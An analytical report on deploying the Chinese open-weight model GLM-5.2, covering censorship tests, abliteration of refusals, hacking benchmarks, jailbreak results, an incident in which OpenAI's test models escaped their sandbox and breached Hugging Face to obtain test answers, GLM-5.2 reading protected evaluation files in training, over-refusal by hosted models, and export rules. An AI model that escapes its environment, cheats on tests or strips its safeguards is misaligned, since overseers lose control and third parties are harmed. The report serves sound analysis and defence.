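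The edited Qwen is an "abliterated" model, one from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse. The editor compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference gives a direction, *r*, associated with refusal. With *r* scaled to length one, the editor replaces each weight matrix *W* that writes into the model's internal state with

(I − r rᵀ) W,

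where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the output that points along *r* and leaves the rest alone. The edit adds no information about China, so there is little reason to expect it to correct everything the model has learned to say.

Ko also measured the model's position on Taiwan. Each test item paired a statement of Taiwan's position with one of Beijing's. The score was the chance that the model agreed with Taiwan's statement minus the chance that it agreed with Beijing's, so +1 meant full agreement with Taiwan and −1 full agreement with Beijing. In Simplified Chinese, the original Qwen averaged −0.36 and the edited version −0.15. In English, the edited model still agreed 80 per cent of the time that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China.

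Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and scored the models against the position of Taiwan's constitution, which is a political choice. Both versions of Qwen were also heavily compressed. But Ko tested both in the same way, so neither point explains the difference between the two versions. The edit did correct some falsehoods. The original was about as likely to deny that the army fired on civilians in 1989 as to affirm it, while the edited version was clearly more likely to affirm it.

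Fine-tuning can do more than this kind of edit because it gives the model new examples to learn from. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had avoided, and published the result as R1 1776. A developer doing the same with GLM-5.2 has to choose which subjects and languages to cover, and may miss some without noticing. Ko's results show that an absence of refusals is a poor test of whether the retraining worked.

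A builder can also tell the model what to say. Ko gave the edited Qwen a four-sentence instruction describing Taiwan as a sovereign state outside Beijing's control, and its score in Simplified Chinese rose to +0.95. But the instruction supplied the answers to the test. A school can write such an instruction for Taiwan, but not for every event a pupil might ask about.

### How much this matters to a builder

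Businesses seem to use GLM-5.2 mostly for coding, where a political slant hardly matters unless it also weakens the code, as CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek's case. Even on Spörer's financial questions, which covered Chinese companies, Chinese models gave a lasting refusal in only 0.08 per cent of attempts.

Defenders of Chinese models also point out that American ones have slants. The best example is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Ko found that it agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with probability 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, 0.06 in Traditional Chinese and 0.03 in English. NVIDIA had tested it for bias only in English. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 23 per cent of the political requests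 set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

American models aren't guaranteed to answer neutrally either, especially in Chinese. But they were much less slanted than Chinese models in both CAISI's DeepSeek test and the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and Chinese law gives Chinese developers a reason to keep the slant in their models. The State Department's charge that Chinese models "censor dissent" is therefore fair for several of them, though the tests in English provide little evidence that it applies to GLM-5.2's weights.

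The replies about coding and retraining are weaker for education, news and search. People use these products because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell what is missing. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that when Chinese models did answer sensitive questions, they gave shorter responses and disputed the premise, left out key information or invented facts. It also cites a study that found Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism, where readers would be unlikely to look for them.

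Political censorship may be harder to spot in newer models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift away from refusal in Chinese models that handle images as well as text. A test that counts only refusals would record that shift as an improvement.

A school considering GLM-5.2 should therefore test it with the school's own questions, asking each several times, in every language its pupils use, through the host it plans to use in class. Someone who knows the history should then check the answers for missing facts as well as wrong ones. A school where many pupils read Chinese would need to run its own test in Chinese, because nobody seems to have published one for this model.

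## Whether the model helps attackers more than defenders

A school that dislikes GLM-5.2's answers on history can choose another model, but it can't stop criminals from downloading GLM-5.2 and using it to attack the school's network. Axios reported in June 2026, about a week after the release, that security researchers feared the model would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier. The commentator Anders Corr raised a similar alarm in July, using the term "Bugmageddon".

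The main worry is the lack of supervision. If OpenAI catches a customer using ChatGPT for an attack, it can close the account, but Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded weights. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security firm Halcyon, told Axios that criminals have been buying malicious chatbots and stolen API keys from one another. They can now use GLM-5.2 to build their own tools for writing phishing emails and fraud scripts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases weights can never again monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

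Not every criminal can use GLM-5.2 unobserved. Running it at full size takes a very expensive server, and Fireworks can still see anyone who uses the model through its service. The worry applies mainly to states and to gangs that can rent or steal computing power.

Whether the model helps attackers more than defenders also has little bearing on whether an American company should use GLM-5.2, because an insurer that refuses the model doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The critics object to Z.ai's decision to publish the weights. The insurer could help attackers directly if it put GLM-5.2 into a public chatbot, and it would then have to supply the filters and monitoring that Z.ai can't.

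### Finding flaws

Much of the alarm goes back to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, tested how well models find a common flaw called an insecure direct object reference. For example, the insurer's website might show each claim at an address that ends in the claim number. If the site checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the claim is theirs, any customer can change the number and read a stranger's claim. This flaw is hard for scanners to find because it is a missing check, not a dangerous command they can search for.

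Semgrep gave the models the same instructions and the code of four open-source applications with known flaws. It scored their reports with a measure called F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of reported flaws that are real and R is the share of real flaws that the model reports. If an application has 20 such flaws and a model reports ten, seven of them real, then P is 70 per cent, R is 35 per cent and F1 is 47 per cent. A model can't score well by reporting everything, or by reporting only the one flaw it is sure of.

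GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent. Claude Code scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 but 28 per cent with newer versions of Opus, and GPT-5.5 scored 20 per cent. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents for each real flaw it found.

The ranking depends heavily on the software around each model. GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent inside Semgrep's product, which lists the places where a user can request data and then directs the model to them. That is three times its score without this help. GLM-5.2 and Claude also ran in different software, so the test can't show which model is better. Semgrep warned that this was one task, one dataset and one run.

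There was also reason to suspect GLM-5.2 of cheating, because Z.ai had disclosed that it cheated more in training than GLM-5.1, for example by reading protected evaluation files. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested whether the models had understood the flaws they reported. GLM-5.2's findings were sound, because it stopped reporting each flaw when Semgrep repaired it and scanned again, and it did not flag safe code that looked similar.

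Semgrep tested the models on the hardest of the four applications, which had 27 known flaws. GLM-5.2 found 14 per cent of them in an average scan, the same as Opus 4.8. Over five scans it found 22 per cent, against 15 per cent for Opus, because it reported different flaws each time while Opus mostly reported the same ones. All five general-purpose models in the test missed the same 19 flaws.

An inconsistent search like this is more useful to an attacker, who can run it many times and needs only one flaw, than to a defender, who would like to find all 27. But defenders also have an advantage that the test doesn't measure, because Semgrep gave the models the source code. An outsider usually doesn't have the code for a private system such as the insurer's website.

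Graphistry tested the model on investigating security incidents, which is closer to a defender's job. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, the best result for an open-weight model and equal to some closed ones. Claude Opus solved 35 when run inside Graphistry's own software, so here too the surrounding tools made a difference.

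Several publications then compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted access to because of its hacking ability. SecureWorld's *Alert* rated the two roughly equal at finding flaws, citing Semgrep and the Wall Street Journal. Asokan (2026), in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*, also repeats the Journal's claim that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding bugs. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) went further, saying that GLM-5.2 matches the capabilities of Claude Fable 5. Semgrep never tested Mythos, despite the title of its article, so its results don't support any of these claims.

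### Building attacks

CAISI tested Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April, and found GLM-5.2 well behind it. In ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the official fix, which shows where the flaw is. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws and gives partial credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult practice challenges in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system.

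| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI and Semgrep can both be right, because finding a flaw and building an attack take different skills. A model can notice a missing check by reading a few files, but to attack a browser it has to take control of the program's memory through a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before.

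Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model cannot retry any of them. A model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time completes the attack in about 72 per cent of attempts, while one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time completes it in about 19 per cent. Real agents can retry, which narrows the gap, but they can also make mistakes that they fail to detect.

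For some flaws, however, most of the work of an attack is finding the flaw. Once somebody knows that the insurer's site doesn't check who owns a claim, they can read other people's claims just by changing a number. GLM-5.2's weakness at building exploits doesn't prevent attacks like this.

Two other evaluators also found that the model struggles with long attacks. AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks, on which it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. AISI then tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best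 performance out of the model, and thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do.

The security research firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that the model solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, though it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. It also solved none of the open-ended research tasks on real targets. Irregular judged the model about as capable at hacking overall as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. CAISI had also compared it with Opus 4.6. Three organisations reached much the same estimate using different tests, so that estimate is more credible than any claim of parity with Mythos.

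Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so by June anyone could already buy about this much hacking ability under Anthropic's supervision. GLM-5.2 made it available more cheaply and without that supervision. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI's average cost at list prices was $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

How much criminals gained from this is unclear. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen in use wasn't very good, and that hackers' skill with these tools lagged behind their ambition. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests.

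### What the safeguards stop

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with harmful work. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits as a technical task. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, recorded no refusals on the hacking and biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

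| Test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| CAISI: 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI: the same requests, with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Still refused most |
| CAISI: 10 exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench | Refused none |
| CAISI: sensitive biology questions | Answered more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models |
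| SaferAI: offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both good and bad uses | Refused none |

The results probably differ because the testers asked for different things. CAISI made the bad intention obvious in its 30 requests, because much security work is legitimate and a model that refused all of it would be useless to defenders. SaferAI's tasks seem closer to CAISI's exploit-building tasks, which present a technical problem without mentioning a victim. Whether GLM-5.2 refuses apparently depends more on the stated purpose of a request than on the danger of the work.

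That would also explain what Axios heard about hackers on Russian-language forums, who were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals. Claiming good intentions was often enough, so the refusals won't stop many attackers, who can hide their purpose. CAISI's public jailbreaks, by contrast, left the malicious purpose in the request and often made the answers less detailed.

Stricter safeguards can also hinder defenders. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test with it. A security team doing the same work for legitimate reasons would have run into the same refusals.

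The biology results need more caution because CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would count as full compliance. The results show that GLM-5.2 is less restrained than American models, which is a fair criticism of Z.ai, but they don't show that the model could guide someone through making a biological weapon.

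All these tests used the model as Z.ai released it. People who have the weights can remove its safeguards, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, GLM-5.2 helped a company investigate a real attack by OpenAI's AI models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) tested how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. It reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that customers normally get, to measure the most the models could do. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models could get software packages from outside only through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to escape the environment, and moved through OpenAI's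 research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.

The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software, which let the attackers run their own code on a Hugging Face machine. From there they collected passwords and access keys, and over a weekend they moved into several internal groups of servers.

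Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July. The research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says the models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face found that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

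Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. They also had to reconstruct the attackers' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs. It doesn't name the models, but says the providers' filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and a filter can't distinguish an attacker submitting such text from a victim. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Self-hosting also kept the working credentials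 in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face names GLM-5.2 only for the analysis of the log and doesn't identify the models in its monitoring system. Some accounts credit GLM-5.2 with more. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack, and SiliconANGLE's headline described it as battling the attacker. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and agents with stopping the intrusion.

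When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose models had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

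The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender when hosted models refuse. It isn't an example of what critics fear from GLM-5.2, because the attack came from closed American models run by their own developer. But it shows what capable models can do once someone relaxes their safeguards, and anyone can do that to an open-weight model.

One case can't show how often defenders need such help, or that they need a Chinese model. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with any other open-weight model, so an American one might have done the same job. It also gives no measure of how accurate the analysis was. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has used the incident to argue for wider access to AI. Still, the company wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

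At least one other team had the same trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its author's security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker.

American developers can reduce the problem by relaxing the filters for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. But a company has to join such a programme before an attack, and many small firms won't have done so. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before they need it. The model doesn't have to be GLM-5.2, though in July GLM-5.2 was one of the few open-weight models strong enough for the work.

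### Which side gains more

Nobody has measured whether GLM-5.2 helps attackers or defenders more. Its abilities favour defenders somewhat, since it is better at reading code and logs than at completing an attack. A defender also has the source code of its own systems and can search it before an attacker can.

The lack of supervision favours attackers. Defenders have other places to get help, and some have had access to much stronger models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Criminals can't apply for such programmes, so an unsupervised model is more useful to them. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a repair, test it and get users to install it. In the meantime, an attacker can study the repair to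 learn where the flaw was, much as the models do in ExploitBench.

The evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 moderately helps both attackers and defenders, though its trouble with long attacks limits how much it helps attackers. That limit may not last. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The insurer should therefore search its own code for flaws, whatever it thinks of Chinese models, because someone else may be using one to search that code.

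### Training a model to know less about hacking

Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The aim was to reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge in the model that a safeguard would have to protect.

The approach suits open-weight models because it doesn't depend on refusals, which users can remove to recover abilities the model already has. If the model lacks a skill, users have to teach it to the model. But the approach probably can't remove all hacking ability, because much of it comes from general programming ability, which developers want to keep.

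Training a model this way also hinders defenders, because investigating a break-in requires much of the same knowledge as committing one. A version of GLM-5.2 trained this way might have been less useful to Hugging Face in July.

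## Dependence on decisions in Beijing and Washington

Z.ai can't alter a copy of GLM-5.2 that a company has already downloaded. Similarly, when Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro to know less about hacking, nothing changed for people who had already downloaded an earlier Kimi. But a company using GLM-5.2 still relies on others for newer versions, fixes, the software that runs the model and the legal right to keep using it. Z.ai controls some of these, and the Chinese and American governments could interfere with the rest.

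### What a download doesn't include

A developer can often fix an ordinary program with a small update, but fixing a language model usually takes more training, and users receive the result as a new model. GLM-5.3 is the closest thing GLM-5.2 has had to an update. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and all its gains come from further training, according to Z.ai's model card. An insurer that wants those gains has to accept the new model's other behaviour too, and test everything again. If it has the skill, the insurer could instead train the fault out of GLM-5.2 without needing anyone's permission.

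The programs that load the weights and answer requests are less of a worry. Open-source projects such as vLLM and SGLang maintain them, and noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* lists both among seven ways to run the newer model. The two models share an architecture, so these projects have a reason to keep GLM-5.2 working while people use GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.2's training data doesn't cover programming libraries released after it was trained, so the insurer will have to include more reference material in its requests each year.

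The MIT licence strongly protects the right to use GLM-5.2. It has no expiry date and no clause that lets Z.ai cancel it, although it isn't explicitly irrevocable, as the Apache licence is. Anyone with a copy of the model may pass it on, so it would stay available even if Z.ai took down its page. But the licence covers only the files released with it. It doesn't oblige Z.ai to publish a successor or to offer one on the same terms, and it can't override a law.

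### From the July meetings to the October rules

In the month before 8 July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes possible limits on both closed and open models. Officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

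Chen Bing, a Chinese legal scholar at Nankai University, had already proposed how such limits could work at a court roundtable in May. Developers would file a notice for basic open models and undergo a security assessment for leading ones. In principle, they would not publish models that bear on national security. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) judged in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the idea was gaining support.

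Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 that same month. Subscribers and API customers got it at once, but Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the model's hacking skill, which had grown more than Z.ai intended. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Until the weights were released in late August, anyone who wanted to use the new model had to send their data to Z.ai.

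GLM-5.3's licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a security review for hosts with revenue above $10 billion. According to noze, Z.ai decides the scope and method of that review. Products that build the model into particular features are exempt, so even a very large insurer could put GLM-5.3 in a claims assistant without a review. The insurer might still have fewer hosts to choose from if the biggest cloud companies refuse to let a Chinese company review them. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT licence.

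On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption appears to cover GLM-5.2. Access to its successors is less certain, because the draft targets top-ranked foundation models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

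| Route | Treatment under the October proposals |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public, such as GLM-5.2's | Exempt |
| New open weights containing listed technology | Registration now, simplified licensing later |
| A private licence to use listed technology abroad | Registration now, an export licence later |
| Z.ai's API, website and apps | Exempt |

Beijing would leave open the route that sends a builder's code to Z.ai and put controls on the one that keeps it in-house, the opposite of what a cautious American builder would want. In AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself.

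The registration process seems light so far. A company must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements suit a private sale better than a file anyone can download. Even so, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration by 22 October, six days after the notice, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers the open release of some models it hasn't published yet. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and registration remains compulsory until the revised catalogue takes effect.

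Beijing has reasons to keep approving such releases. Outside developers improve the models for free, and Cheung and Wang point out that China's chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model once its weights are public. Z.ai also needs open releases. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said in 2025 that the company had to be open to enter the American market because people there "just don't accept your API".

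The case for expecting China to restrict releases gets stronger as its models improve. Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changed little, partly because the United States already had stronger models. That reason will no longer hold if Chinese models catch up. For the next version or two, delays and paperwork seem more likely than a complete stop to releases, but a builder can't count on getting every successor as quickly as GLM-5.2 or on equally generous terms.

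### What the Entity List restricts

Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, for allegedly helping China's military. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force.

The listing restricts only what Americans supply to Z.ai, but that includes software and technology as well as goods, and licences are hard to get.

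| What an American company does | Does the listing restrict it? |
|---|---|
| Downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it | No, because nothing goes to Z.ai |
| Rents GLM-5.2 from an American host | No |
| Pays for Z.ai's API | Not the payment, but possibly the code or technical data it sends |
| Publishes an improved version for everyone | Generally not, because the rules exempt most published software |
| Sells Z.ai advanced chips | Yes |

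The listing's effect on API use is uncertain. Most business software needs no licence for export to Singapore, but a listing normally covers everything under the export rules. An insurer that pastes unpublished source code into a request might therefore be exporting software to a listed company. The listing may not cover the Singapore company that provides the API, depending on whether Commerce named it and how the department treats subsidiaries. Commerce extended listings to majority-owned subsidiaries in September 2025 but suspended the change that November. An insurer that wants to send its own code to Z.ai should ask an export lawyer first.

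The listing can also affect builders who never deal with Z.ai, because it makes the chips needed to train a successor harder for the company to buy. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, said in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. A builder counting on a better GLM next year therefore depends on American export policy as well as on Beijing.

### The distillation allegation

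American officials have mostly accused companies other than Z.ai of distillation. When the House inquiry began in April, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of the developers at issue. Earlier that month, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee on China that Beijing was running an illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities.

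The two House chairmen write in the November report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. This is a stronger kind of evidence than Graphistry's suspicion about GLM-5.2, because OpenAI or Anthropic can see thousands of linked accounts sending similar questions, while someone who has only the finished model can see only that it resembles another model.

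Z.ai didn't answer Axios' questions about the suspected distillation, but it has said that it trained GLM-5.3 on a large number of simulated tasks, many of them built by AI agents, and used separate agents to grade the model's attempts. Training like this could explain much of the improvement over GLM-5.2. However, such agents can run on any company's model, so Z.ai's description doesn't settle whether distillation took place.

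If the allegation is true, Z.ai probably broke the American companies' terms of use. A builder does not agree to those terms by downloading GLM-5.2, so a lawsuit against the builder would be difficult. But the MIT licence offers no protection if somebody sues anyway, and a large client might not want to take that risk. The greater risk is political. The House report includes recommendations for penalising "illicit extraction", and a penalty on Z.ai could make its models harder to use or host. American developers are also trying to stop distillation, so if GLM's progress did depend on their models' outputs, later versions may improve more slowly.

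### From an inquiry to a proposed ban

US attempts to restrict Chinese AI predate GLM-5.2. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, as SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* reported. Texas, New York and Virginia had already banned DeepSeek from government devices early that year, and Australia had done the same at the national level. Those early bans did not apply to private companies.

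The House inquiry into private companies began on 29 April 2026. The chairmen first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and added DoorDash in late July. They also began to ask whether the United States had a good enough open-weight strategy, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the request to DoorDash politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

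By then, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models based on their country of origin, and labels showing that origin. Senator Cotton wanted a ban for federal contractors. Nvidia had signed the July letter supporting open models. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3. His argument concerned what a model can do, so it would apply equally to an American one. OpenAI also competes with these models, and it now employs Dean Ball, who had predicted that open weights would leave AI to the state.

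Test results from that summer gave some support to each side. GLM-5.3's jump on ExploitBench supports Brockman. But when the American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it failed to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

On 20 November the chairmen published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origins, data and training, and into how companies obtain them. The published parts show widespread use but no wrongdoing by the users. In the parts it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken a law.

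DoorDash, which gave the most detailed figures, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so data on payments to Chinese developers would not have shown this use. The committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if the models run on American soil.

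The case that Beijing wants other countries to depend on its AI is stronger than the case that they already do. The chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex, which outsiders can't check.

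Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen base this on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The chairmen also write, however, that replacing a model in a single product can take months, and DoorDash gave a figure of six months for a model embedded in a larger system.

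Both estimates could be right, since a whole economy takes longer to change than one product. A better reason to expect slow removal is that nobody knows where all the copies are. A company can download a model, change it, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Cursor did with Composer 2. A renamed model inside a supplier's software is much harder for inspectors to find than a Huawei radio on a mast. This supports the committees' recommendation that organisations find out which models they are running, whether or not the government bans any.

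The chairmen also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would leave most private use of GLM-5.2 legal. The ban's effect on the insurer would depend on how its terms were defined. An insurer with a federal contract might have to stop using the model, either for that contract alone or throughout the company. The US government counts financial services among its critical infrastructure sectors, so a broad definition of "sensitive" could include insurers with no government business.

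The recommendations bind nobody until Congress or a government agency acts on them. Cheung and Wang point out that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department could still try to stop companies from using a Chinese model. It can prohibit transactions in technology from countries it regards as adversaries, and in 2024 it used that power to ban the sale of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar ban on a Chinese model would work best against hosts and large companies, but would do little to stop individuals from running copies at home.

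### What it takes to replace GLM-5.2

Suppose the insurer has fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on 20,000 past letters with approved answers to draft replies to claims, and a new federal client refuses to accept a Chinese model.

The insurer probably didn't retrain all of the model's weights. A common and cheaper method leaves each large table of weights, *W*, as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

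*B* and *A* are two narrow tables that contain far fewer numbers than *W*. The insurer owns them, but they are corrections specific to GLM-5.2. They are useless for another company's model because its tables have different sizes, and even where the sizes match, the number at a given position has a different function. The corrections would fit GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture and was developed from the same base model, and they might work there, but the insurer would have to test them.

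| Part of the product | Move to GLM-5.3 | Move to an American open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 letters and approved answers | Keep | Keep, after checking for text that GLM-5.2 wrote |
| Test cases and grading rules | Keep | Keep |
| Customer database, screens and access rules | Keep | Keep |
| The fine-tuned correction | Test, and retrain if necessary | Retrain |
| Prompts and instructions for using tools | Adjust | Rewrite |
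| Server setup and compression | Check | Redo |
| Tests of accuracy and security | Repeat | Repeat |
| Approval by lawyers and clients | Review the new licence | Repeat |

GLM-5.3 wouldn't satisfy this client, so the last column applies to the insurer. The computing is the easy part. If each letter and its answer come to 2,000 tokens and the model goes through the set three times, it processes 120 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations for a replacement with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.2. Eight H200 chips could do that in around four hours at a quarter of their top speed. Even with several failed attempts, the insurer would finish training within days.

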